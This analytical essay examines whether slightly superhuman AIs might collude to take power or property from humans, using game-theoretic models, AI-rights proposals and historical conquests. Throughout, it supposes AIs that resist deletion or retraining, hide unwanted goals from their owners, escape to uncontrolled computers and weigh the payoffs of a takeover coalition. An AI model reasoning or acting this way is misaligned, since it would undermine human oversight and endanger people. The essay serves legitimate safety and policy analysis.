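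Karnofsky conceded that there was no clear answer to why AIs should be expected to cooperate. He made the modest and plausible claim that they were at least reasonably likely to share many goals, or to find it easier to work with each other than with humans, if developers made them all by very similar processes.

### Who would be left out

If some agents banded together to take what others had, they would have to decide whom to exclude. Research on ethnic politics helps explain why they might exclude humans.

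In *Why Ethnic Politics and "Pork" Tend to Go Together* (1999), Fearon, whose theory of war appears above, argues that coalitions tend to form along ethnic lines when politicians reward their supporters with government jobs and contracts. Each extra supporter leaves less for the rest, so a coalition does best if it is just large enough to win. It then has to stop everyone else from joining. Ethnicity is a convenient test of membership because people can't easily change their ancestry, whereas anybody can sign up to a party or claim to share its beliefs.

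Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman apply similar reasoning to violence in *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict* (2013). Suppose 100 people own a plot of land each, and 60 of them can seize the other 40 plots, with each attacker losing the equivalent of 0.3 of a plot in the process. Each attacker ends up with 100/60 − 0.3, or about 1.37 plots, and so gains from the attack. But if 30 of the losers can pass themselves off as winners, 90 people share the land, and each attacker ends up with only about 0.81 plots, less than they started with. A difference that people can see and can't change makes the attack profitable by preventing the losers from joining the winners.

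Neither work is about AI, so applying them to AIs is an inference. The difference between humans and AIs is about as hard to change as any difference could be. A human might pass for an AI in an email, but not when the winners divided up land and power stations. The same difference would let humans exclude AIs just as easily, and the law already excludes AIs from owning property.

However, AIs also differ by the model they come from and the country they work for, and a coalition could form around any of these differences. Which one it chose would depend partly on who had something worth taking. In Barnett's first scenario, AIs hold 72 units of power and humans hold 8. Suppose wealth is divided the same way, any group with more than half of the power can take everything, and fighting causes no losses.

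| Coalition | Wealth per unit of power, before | Wealth per unit of power, after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the AIs (72 units) | 1 | 80/72 = 1.11 | 11% |
| Just over half of the power, all held by AIs (41 units) | 1 | 80/41 = 1.95 | 95% |

Each AI would gain little here from an alliance of all AIs against all humans, because humans have little to take and many AIs would share it. A narrow majority would gain far more by robbing everyone else, including 31 units' worth of AIs. Those AIs would have good reason to side with the humans.

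The result is very different if humans still own most of the wealth after AIs have gained most of the power. If humans owned 72 of the 80 units of wealth, an alliance of all the AIs would increase its wealth tenfold by robbing them. The smaller coalition would do better still, but about 95% of what it took would come from humans. On this reasoning, humans are in the most danger when they are rich and weak, as they might be if AIs ran the economy, the police and the armed forces on behalf of human owners. AIs that had become rich would have less to gain from attacking humans, and might also fear being robbed next.

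### What one AI would weigh before joining

A plan that would benefit AIs as a group may still be a bad risk for each of them. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) describes what an AI would have to consider before trying to take over the world or helping others do so.

An AI would consider joining a coalition against humans only if it makes plans and sticks to them, and if it cares about results far enough in the future for a takeover to succeed and be of use to it. An AI that wants only to finish a piece of code in the next ten minutes has no reason to join a rebellion that will take a year. Carlsmith expects companies to build AIs that meet these conditions, because they will want AIs that can run a business or manage a pension for years. But he thinks AIs that care only about nearer results could do many useful tasks.

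An AI that can plan a takeover still needs a reason to prefer it to the best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith compares such an AI to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She would have a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but would spend her life on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job and salary, how much she wants money she must spend in hiding, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how badly she wants to avoid getting caught.

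Carlsmith doesn't turn this into a formula, but it comes to something like the following. Joining is worthwhile for an AI if:

*p* × (*V* − *I*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of success to this AI, *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, *F* is the value of failure, and *B* is the value of the best peaceful alternative.

More partners raise *p*, the chance of success, but can lower *V*. Carlsmith notes that an AI that needs help from AIs with other values can expect less power for its own values afterwards. The example in the table has eight equally strong groups of AIs, each with different goals, in a world whose resources are worth 100. Under peace, each group has 10 and humans have 20. A winning coalition takes everything and shares it equally among its member groups, and a failed one gets nothing. The chances of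 success are invented, and the AIs are assumed to have no inhibitions.

| Groups that join | Chance of success | Each group's share if they win | Expected value to each group | Better than 10 under peace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | No |
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 8 | 75% | 12.5 | 9.4 | No |

Only a coalition of four is worth joining, and it would take twice as much from the other AIs as from humans. Quite small changes would make it not worth joining. If each group's aversion to the necessary lying and killing reduced the value of winning by 6, the expected value would drop from 12.5 to 9.5. A penalty that made failure worth −6 instead of zero would have the same effect.

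Poverty has the opposite effect. If each AI group had only 4 under peace and humans had 68, every plan in the table would be better than peace, even a single group acting alone with a 95% chance of failure. It would then be worthwhile for all eight groups to unite against humans, who would own most of the wealth.

Shared goals would not always make war more attractive. If all eight groups wanted the same thing, they would gain nothing by robbing one another. In the richer case, they would have 80 between them under peace, which is more than the 75 they could expect from a 75% chance of taking the whole 100. In the poorer case, they would have only 32, so the same gamble would be well worth taking. Giving AIs more to lose therefore helps prevent war whether or not they are united, although it leaves humans with a smaller share.

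Carlsmith's framework shows that the usual argument for AI takeover depends heavily on the AI having extreme power. An AI that is almost certain to win doesn't need to worry about failure, and if it has many ways to win, it can probably find one that doesn't violate any scruples it has. Even a very slight preference for ruling the world is then enough to motivate a takeover. A slightly superhuman AI, by contrast, would need partners and might well lose. If it could win only through deception and killing, even roughly trained inhibitions could hold it back.

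In a reply to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett argues that takeover could be a bad choice even for AIs that were sure to win, because they might lose more by fighting than they gained over peaceful trade. He also expects other AIs, including ones that care nothing for humans, to resist any takeover that would interfere with their own plans. He thinks any war for control of the world will probably be between mixed alliances of humans and AIs. He has put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

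One participant in the discussion rated the peaceful alternative much lower. He expected AIs to share almost none of our values, and to choose plans that looked harmless but slowly improved their position. If he is right, *B* in the formula might be close to zero, and AIs' good behaviour would be only weak evidence that they were content. That is less likely for an AI that can get rich legally and trusts humans to let it keep what it earns.

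### Losing control without a coalition

Humans could lose power even if AIs never united. Carlsmith distinguishes between AIs that work together and AIs that stop obeying humans independently. Suppose humans rely on one company's AIs to contain another's. If both companies' AIs stop obeying, each for their own reasons, humans lose that protection without any conspiracy. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about avoiding a single all-powerful AI, but only because other powerful AIs would keep it in check. Humans would then depend on those other AIs, and he thinks that dependence is much harder to avoid.

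Even if companies keep firm control of their AIs, as Kulveit pictures, the companies and governments directing the AIs might pursue profit or power in ways that no longer serve ordinary people. Nobody knows how to align those institutions with humanity either. Barnett concedes that his case against takeover covers only violent or unlawful takeovers, and doesn't address a future in which people voluntarily hand control to AIs bit by bit. Critics suggested that AIs might win people over to a new ideology, or lobby for laws that let their factories make the planet uninhabitable. Such a process could be as bad as a war for the people living through it, even if it were legal.

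Karnofsky is less fatalistic than his essay's title suggests. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he described a good outcome in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people do with criminals today. Even if AIs with their own values did team up and take over, he thought it was not clear that everyone would die, since letting humans live well on Earth might take a tiny fraction of the AIs' resources. Whether the AIs would give up even that much depends on how they regard humans, who could no longer force them to.

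## Whether AIs would respect human property

Barnett also made an exception for AIs outside human culture. Most human adults have a job and a bank account and would lose a great deal if courts stopped enforcing contracts. AIs have no such stake, because the law treats an AI as software that its owner can copy, retrain or delete, and the owner keeps everything it earns. Several writers propose giving AIs some of the rights that companies have, so that AIs would come to depend on the same rules that protect human property.

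### Why both sides might attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models the current legal situation as a game. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Simon Goldstein is the philosopher whose work on war between humans and AIs appears above. The AIs in their model are misaligned, plan strategically and have roughly human-level power, a range that includes slightly superhuman AI.

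Each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Humans attack by shutting AIs down or retraining them to want something else, and AIs attack by permanently disempowering humans. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the AIs.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. The AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored each other.

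Humans would have a reason to attack even a fairly harmless AI. If a company owns an AI whose goals match its own by 40%, a replacement that matches by 80% is worth much more, so the company will want to replace the AI. The company would get the benefit, but the AI might retaliate against anyone likely to take the company's side. Legal punishment wouldn't deter an AI that already expected to be deleted.

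The payoff of 5,000 is for a surprise attack by AIs that would probably succeed, but a single slightly superhuman AI would be much weaker. If it had a 2% chance of winning 5,000, attacking would be worth 100 on average, which is far less than the 3,000 it gets if humans leave it alone but more than the nothing it gets if they shut it down. A weaker AI's decision therefore depends more on what it expects humans to do to it.

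### Why a right to survive may not be enough

One remedy would be to forbid companies to delete AIs or change their goals without consent. Humans could still make the AIs work for them. Salib and Goldstein model this by replacing "attack" with "exploit" for humans, and "ignore" with "obey" for AIs:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

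Here, humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey. The AIs get a payoff of 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by rebelling. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans are safe only while they keep exploiting the AIs. If they stopped, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking.

This peace is also fragile. Suppose an attack on AIs that don't fight back is worth *W* to humans, and the law makes humans give *t* of this to the AIs. The AIs obey only if *t* is more than 1,000, and humans keep exploiting them only if *W* − *t* is more than 3,000, so *W* must be above 4,000 for the peace to hold. It was 5,000 in the first table, but at 3,999 no version of these rights would keep the peace.

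AIs would also have good reason to doubt that the rights would last. Every protection requires humans to give something up, so humans would be tempted to repeal it, especially if they expected the AIs to grow stronger. This is the same commitment problem that can cause a war in the bargaining model.

### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. Courts can enforce an ordinary sale, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. But a contract not to go to war would be useless, since there might be no courts left after one side broke it.

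Without enforceable contracts, even a sale is a small prisoner's dilemma. The buyer's payoff comes first:

| No enforceable contract | Seller keeps the goods | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer doesn't pay | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| Buyer pays | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each side gains by cheating, so no sale takes place. If a court makes cheats pay damages and legal costs, both sides do best by keeping their word:

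| Enforceable contract | Seller keeps the goods | Seller delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer doesn't pay | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

A gain of 3 is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, but an attack happens only once, while the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 sales, each has gained 5,001. The original game then becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
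|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein ignore that people usually prefer gains now to gains later, and write that including this would generally just mean that more sales were needed. But an impatient agent might not find trade worthwhile however long it lasted. If an agent values a gain in the next round at *δ* times the same gain now, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which is more than 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one sale a day, the agent would have to value a gain a year from now at 80% or more of the same gain today, and with one sale a week, at 97% or more.

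The model also requires that nobody knows when trade will end. If both sides knew that AIs would have no use for humans after 2040, the AIs would do best to attack just before then. Humans would foresee this and attack a little earlier, and by the same reasoning each side would want to attack earlier still, until the best time to attack was now. If AI keeps improving quickly, both sides might be able to guess the date well enough for this to matter.

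Even when trade is worth more than war, peace is not certain. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. How much fear it takes depends on the value of trade:

| Value of lasting trade to each side | Trade is the better choice if the chance of being attacked is below |
|---|---|
| 5,100 | 9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights early, while the AIs are still too weak to be a threat, partly to show that humans mean to keep trading with them. Humans could make such AIs work for nothing, so paying them would be a costly and therefore believable sign of that intention.

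Some evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict between humans. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 survey of research found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. These results concern people who also have families, consciences and elections, so they are only weak evidence about how AIs would behave.

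Rights could also make AIs more dangerous by making them rich. An AI could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself until it no longer needed to fear humans or trade with them. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve or copy themselves freely, and would limit their privacy. AIs that broke these rules would face severe penalties, which become possible once AIs have something to lose.

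Salib and Goldstein conclude that giving AIs rights is much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, but their argument depends on war between humans and AIs being almost certain without those rights. If slightly superhuman AIs could be kept under control for several years, humans would have more to lose by granting them property during that time. A company might still offer an AI narrower terms, such as a promise to preserve a copy of it if it admits to an unwanted goal.

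### Freedom as an alternative to control

Barnett reached a similar proposal by thinking about deception. He expects misaligned AIs that can make long-term plans to appear before any AI could seize power by force. They could try to escape to computers their owners don't control, or persuade people to give them more freedom. If humans respond only by tightening control, an AI that reveals an unwanted goal can expect retraining, so it will learn to hide its goals better. If it could legally sell its work and keep the money, it would have less reason to hide them.

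Barnett would combine freedom for AIs with some controls, and thinks little would be lost if AIs turned out to be aligned, since they could give their wages to the people they cared about. Byrnes compared the proposal to preventing burglary by handing burglars the money. Whatever the law permits, he argued, some AIs will want things it forbids and look for ways to deceive people.

Legal freedom would at least remove the motive to avoid deletion or retraining, which almost every misaligned AI with long-term goals would share. AIs might still want to evade taxes or cheat customers, but courts have long dealt with people who do the same. Crimes as large as the pandemic in Byrnes's earlier example would remain much harder to deter.

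### Why AIs might fear being next

The trade argument fails if humans have nothing AIs want to buy. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi suggests a reason for AIs to respect human property even if no human can do useful work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, where Barnett also works.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to take it all, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. Every other American would get about $3,000 if the proceeds were shared equally. Assadi thinks other Americans leave Alaskans alone partly because they care about them, but mainly because nobody would feel that their own property was safe afterwards. People in Wyoming might wonder whether they were next, and people everywhere would have much less reason to work or invest. When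 the Bolsheviks tried to abolish private property after 1917, for example, industrial output fell by 80%.

If AIs that relied on property rights robbed humans because humans had become useless, every AI would expect to be robbed when a newer model made it obsolete. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan asked about the most advanced AIs, which might never become obsolete. Assadi answered that they would still need weaker AIs to work for them, and that those workers might strike or demand higher pay if they feared being robbed.

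Suppose the economy produces 100 a year, weaker AIs do 40% of the work, and human owners receive 10. The strongest AIs could gain at most 10 a year by taking what humans receive. If the weaker AIs then worked a quarter less, output would also fall by 10. The strongest AIs could still benefit from the robbery, since others would bear part of the loss, but they would gain much less than 10 a year.

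Whether the fear of being robbed next would stop AIs from robbing humans depends on humans' share of all wealth. If humans own a fraction *h* and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns, each AI's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). Ignoring the cost of fighting, an AI that cares only about its expected wealth would be worse off if the robbery raised its chance of later losing everything by more than *h*.

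| Humans' share of wealth | Each AI's wealth after the robbery | Robbery is a mistake if it adds this much to the risk of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 times | More than 1% |
| 10% | 1.11 times | More than 10% |
| 90% | 10 times | More than 90% |

Alaska resembles the first row, since its property is less than 1% of American wealth. Humans are in the second row in Barnett's scenarios if wealth matches power, and Assadi's argument still looks quite good there. The argument is very weak in the third row, because AIs would be taking nearly everything in the world. The first AIs to receive property rights would start roughly in that position, though they would also be at their weakest then.

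Fear of being next also protects people less from a special tax than from total robbery. Americans could accept a somewhat higher tax on Alaskan oil without fearing for their own homes, and AIs could probably accept a higher tax on human-owned land without fearing for their own property. Assadi expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose property, but he doesn't think these would amount to the destruction of humanity. From a selfish standpoint, losing half of one's savings would still be a serious harm.

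### What could replace the existing rules

AIs would keep the existing property rules only if they couldn't easily agree on different ones. Assadi considers three alternatives: a single AI that owns everything, a system for AIs that are exceptionally good at cooperating, and a system for AIs alone.

To have nobody to fear, a single AI would have to pull far ahead of all the others. In January 2026, Assadi gave a 5% to 10% chance that better software alone would speed up AI research enough for this, because AIs would still need more chips and data. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That finding makes such a low estimate harder to defend, though it is not evidence that one AI will pull far ahead.

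AIs that could make perfectly reliable agreements with each other might also be able to rob humans without worrying about what they would do to each other later. They might make such agreements by examining each other's inner workings, or by building a "treaty bot" together to enforce a deal. Assadi points out that neural networks are hard to understand even when their inner workings are visible, and that one party could hide a flaw in the bot.

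A group that is much better organised than others doesn't always rob them. Amazon has legal and technical systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach might never understand, yet it doesn't take his cart. But Amazon answers to courts and a government that it doesn't control, and AIs with most of the world's power might not answer to any such authority.

The last alternative would keep property rights for AIs but not for humans. Like Barnett, Assadi thinks that AIs without rights would be more likely to unite against humans. Bringing many kinds of AI gradually into companies that also employ humans would make it less natural to divide the world into AIs and humans.

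Unlike Salib and Goldstein's case, Assadi's doesn't rely on human labour. Salib and Goldstein also take AIs' goals as given, whereas he thinks paying AIs wages would give companies a reason to improve those goals. A company spends a lot of money training an AI, and if the AI owns its wages, the company gets that money back only if the AI wants to pay. Companies would then have little reason to build AIs they couldn't align.

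Filan replied that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could probably make it safe in other ways too, and would not need property rights to protect humans. Assadi agreed that rights would matter much less if alignment were certain to last, but he expects AIs' values to drift. He puts the risk of human extinction or something similar at about 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are personal guesses, but they imply that roughly half the risk would remain even with property rights.

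### A predator with a stake in its victims

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) argues that AIs with no respect for human property might not take everything, even if nobody could punish them. The AI in the paper's model gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. As long as humans lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. A slightly superhuman AI under a working government is ordinarily in this situation. Thompson then removes the government's power to punish and looks for anything else that would restrain the AI.

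The first restraint is competition. If people can move to an area where another AI takes less, an AI that robs them of everything will have few left to rob next year. Let *S* be what it gains by taking everything at once, *s* what it can take in each later period, and *T* what it can take in every period if it is moderate enough for people to stay. The AI will be moderate if it values the next period at *δ* times the present one, where:

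*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, then *δ* must be at least 60/90, or two thirds.

The same formula applies if people have nowhere to go, but for a different reason. A patient AI will tax people rather than take everything they own, because people who have lost everything have little incentive to produce more. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator benefits when his subjects prosper.

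People would be worse off if they had no rival AI to move to. For example, suppose they produce 100 units when nobody taxes them, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. If they can easily move to an AI that takes 20%, they produce 80 units and keep 64. An AI without rivals collects the most by taking 50%, so people produce 50 units and keep 25.

In the last and bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to rob people, so it doesn't care what they produce afterwards. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so people can protect themselves by producing only enough to live on until the AI pays in advance for more. Thompson bases this on a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI and it could gain 40 by ignoring humans, it will pay in advance if it values later delivery at 80% or more of immediate delivery. Otherwise it will ignore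 them, and they will stay at subsistence.

| Situation | What a patient AI does | What an impatient AI does |
|---|---|---|
| People can move to a rival | Takes a moderate share | Takes everything once, after which some people leave |
| One AI controls everyone | Taxes them moderately | Takes everything it can in every period |
| The AI has one chance to rob | Pays in advance | Ignores people, who stay at subsistence |

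The payoffs in the model don't quite match Thompson's claim that human welfare gets worse at each step. When a patient AI pays in advance, people receive the full benefit of trade, which is more than they get from an AI that taxes them. Their ability to protect themselves does get worse. At first they have courts, then they can only leave, then they depend on the AI's interest in future taxes, and finally they have to stay poor so that they are not worth robbing.

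The model covers one AI far stronger than humanity, but a coalition of slightly superhuman AIs that had won a war would be in much the same position. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it doesn't age, although one that expected to be replaced next month might not be. He therefore warns against designing AIs to care only about the near future. Carlsmith takes the opposite view, which is more convincing for slightly superhuman AIs because they would need a long conspiracy to take over.

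Even when these restraints work, life under such an AI could be awful. Thompson accepts that it might enslave people, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education to keep them productive. The restraints also protect only what people will produce in the future. A retired person living on savings has already produced what the AI wants, and would lose it. They would have to rely on Assadi's argument, or on the AIs having a conscience.

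### When humans have little to sell

The restraints Thompson describes and the trade argument from Salib and Goldstein both fail if human work becomes worthless to AIs. Humans could still sell land, minerals or computers until they had none left. After that, trade would continue only if AIs wanted human labour.

Salib and Goldstein think AIs might respect human property because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that wants to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its computers, because any computing time it spent controlling repair robots would be unavailable for mathematics.

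A lawyer hires an accountant because her time is limited, whereas an AI can copy itself. Whether people are useful to an AI depends on which resource it is short of. If it is short of chips, people are useful because they don't need advanced chips to live and their work can save the AI some of its own. If it is short of electricity, people compete with it for the supply, and Salib and Goldstein admit that it might take all the electricity and leave them to starve.

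This objection is much weaker at first for AIs only slightly smarter than humans. They would probably still be worse than people at some physical work, and would need humans to build and repair data centres. But the benefit of hiring people could become small long before it disappeared. If each sale in the trade model brought a gain of 0.3 instead of 3, an AI making one sale a day would have to value next year's gains at about 98% of this year's to prefer trade to a successful attack.

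Barnett also thinks AIs would have less reason to harm humans as humans became less important, just as modern states have little need to fight hunter-gatherers, who no longer get in their way. This is a reasonable argument that AIs would not need to remove humans as obstacles, but people who no longer work might still own enough property to be worth taking.

### Rules that leave humans out

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs could protect one another's property without protecting ours (*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*). A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, because other people understand that he would treat their property differently. Likewise, an AI that robbed humans could still be trustworthy towards other AIs.

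They also imagine a city where the law gives mice most of the property and all the important decisions. Nobody could predict exactly how the humans would take over, but it would be surprising if the mice were still in charge years later. Humans who owned most of a world full of superintelligent AIs would be in the same position as the mice.

The comparison with mice applies only to AIs far above human level. Unlike mice, humans living with slightly superhuman AIs could hire lawyers and notice when someone had changed the terms of a contract. They could also fight back or switch off some of the computers the AIs needed. Hens can't offer a farmer anything in return for leaving their eggs alone, and Assadi makes a similar point in the AXRP interview, saying that people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer. Filan replied that animals do show that they don't want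 to die, and people kill them anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to inspect each other's minds, or to build a new AI that represents all of them, while humans could not tell an honest design from a trap. This too assumes abilities that slightly superhuman AIs might not have. As Kulveit argued about conspiracies, humans could use many of the same methods to check on AIs while the AIs were only slightly smarter. Byrnes suggests that AIs could all agree to take what humans own, and that the terms they offered humans would get worse as war became less harmful to them, until all they offered was a painless death. In his argument, AIs make that final offer only when humans can no longer do much damage.

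But AIs don't have to be far above human level to respect each other's property and not humans'. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that until fairly recently, people often failed to respect the property of humans from other cultures. They belonged to the same species and couldn't read each other's minds, yet they kept strict property laws only among themselves. An AI watching others rob humans might feel no more threatened than a European landowner did when settlers took land overseas. This is the most serious objection to Assadi's argument, because it could apply to the AIs in both of Barnett's scenarios.

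Human property would be harder to separate from AI property if humans and AIs owned things together. If both held shares in the same companies and lent money to the same banks, taking the humans' part could also ruin AIs that had done nothing wrong. But people would have to build up that shared ownership while they still had enough power to set the terms. An AI that got rich under separate laws, or that owned only computing time no human used, would lose little if someone else emptied a human's bank account.

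## What history shows about populations with a modest advantage

People have often faced something like Barnett's question when newcomers with better weapons, more skills or greater numbers settled among them. Some newcomers robbed and enslaved their neighbours, while others made them richer. The outcome depended partly on the size of the newcomers' advantage, but also on whether the weaker side was united, whether the stronger side needed the weaker one, and who controlled the law.

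### Conquest with local allies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that an AI would not need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He uses three conquests of the early 16th century as precedents and concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly with technology and cunning that are better than its opponents', "but not that much better".

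The table follows his account, with population estimates from Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*.

| | Hernán Cortés in Mexico | Francisco Pizarro in Peru | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | Aztec empire of about 6 million | Inca empire of perhaps 10 million | Several richer and more populous states |
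| Existing conflict | Cities that resented Aztec rule | Civil war | Local rivalries |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, partway through | Disputed | None |
| Outcome | Capital fell in 1521 | Spanish control complete by 1572 | Key ports captured by 1513 |

On these figures, Cortés landed with one soldier for every 12,000 people in the Aztec empire, but most of the people who fought on his side were not Spanish. For this reason, Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls it misleading to ask how so few Spaniards defeated so many people, and historians have largely stopped asking. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the two armies may have been about the same size.

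The Spaniards could not have won without their allies. According to Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in a single battle in June 1521 and executed them, and tens of thousands of allied warriors went home. The warriors came back in July, when the city was close to falling. Many more people helped Cortés by not coming to the Aztecs' defence. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a history textbook, puts their number in the hundreds of thousands.

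This correction doesn't undermine Kokotajlo's argument, because he also thinks the allies were crucial. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as persuading people to obey, with each victory bringing in allies for the next battle. The conquerors did not have to be united. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought each other in a civil war before they had finished conquering Peru.

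The precedent suggests that a war involving AIs might not be fought between humans and machines. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge. Barnett also expects any war for control of the world to be between alliances that mix humans and AIs, and finds this fairly reassuring. It is less reassuring given that Cortés's indigenous allies came under Spanish rule after helping him win.

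Cortés's most important allies were the Tlaxcaltecs, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, explains that the Tlaxcaltecs were used to empires that taxed their subjects but left local politics and religion alone. Spain intended to rule directly, so they misjudged what they would get for their help. They kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, and Dyck reports one historian's view that some of the Aztecs' former subjects lived better for a while. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Someone who joined the winning side could therefore have done quite well in their lifetime, while their grandchildren lost most of what the alliance had gained.

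Pizarro relied more on deception. Covey's *Reading between the Lines at Cajamarca* (2019) describes his capture of the Inca ruler Atahuallpa in 1532 as a betrayal in the middle of negotiations. Atahuallpa had about 80,000 warriors, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Last Days of the Incas*, but came to the meeting with an unarmed bodyguard because the Spaniards had offered to fight for him. He had misread what they wanted, so his larger army did little to help him. The Spaniards took him hostage, collected a roomful of gold and two of silver as ransom, and then executed him. Pizarro immediately chose an Inca prince to replace him.

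### How modest the advantage was

Whether these conquests are good precedents for slightly superhuman AI depends on how far ahead the Europeans were. HistoryNet rates Spanish weapons as better in virtually every category, with iron and steel against wood and stone, and cavalry against people who had never seen a horse. Kokotajlo replies that the guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Cortés also nearly lost everything in 1520, when he had to fight his way out of Tenochtitlan at night.

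Steel and horses still look like more than a modest advantage. Afonso's case is a better match, since his enemies sometimes had more cannons and gunpowder than he did, although Portuguese ships were superior. He also achieved less, capturing ports from which Portugal could control trade but leaving the large states of India and the Middle East intact. If his case is the closest one, slightly superhuman AIs might gain control of some very valuable things, such as data centres or payment systems, without being able to rule everyone.

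### Disease and existing wars

Barnett raised the main objection to Kokotajlo's argument in a comment on the essay. He argued that European diseases, above all smallpox, had done most of the damage, and that technology and strategy had mattered relatively little. Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%, they would still have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. Barnett thought a society that loses 90% of its people loses much more than 90% of its strength, because too few people are left to give or carry out orders.

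The historical evidence on populations with a modest advantage is mixed. In Mexico, Cortés had already entered the capital and taken the emperor hostage when smallpox arrived, and the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Historians disagree about how bad the epidemic was. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994) discusses a revisionist article that called it "a mild attack".

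In the usual account of the conquest of Peru, smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and so caused the civil war that Pizarro exploited. *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) questions whether the disease had reached Peru by then. Genetic evidence has not settled the matter. *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came From Europe* (Archaeology Magazine, 2026) reports that researchers recovered smallpox genomes from two mummified people in northern Chile, but the remains date from between 1492 and 1631, so the two could have died before or after Pizarro arrived.

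Afonso had no help from disease. Kokotajlo initially limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three long histories of the conquests. The limited conclusion seems the safer one to draw from Mexico and Peru, but it is still worrying, because a population of AIs could take advantage of a war or a pandemic without having caused it.

Being useful to a conqueror can save people from extermination and still leave them much worse off. Spain had few settlers in the Americas and depended on the people it conquered to mine, farm and carry goods, so it had good reason to keep them alive. But it forced many of them to work and moved whole communities off their land.

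### A rich minority and a redundant elite

Uganda shows how little protection economic usefulness can give to people without political power. In August 1972, the military ruler Idi Amin gave the country's Asians 90 days to leave. They made up at most about 80,000 of around 10 million people but owned much of the country's trade and industry. The army had no advantage over them in education or business skill, but it had the guns. Amin's government handed out more than 5,000 of the Asians' firms, farms and estates, largely to soldiers and political favourites. Many of the new owners could not run them, and industrial output fell steeply over the following years.

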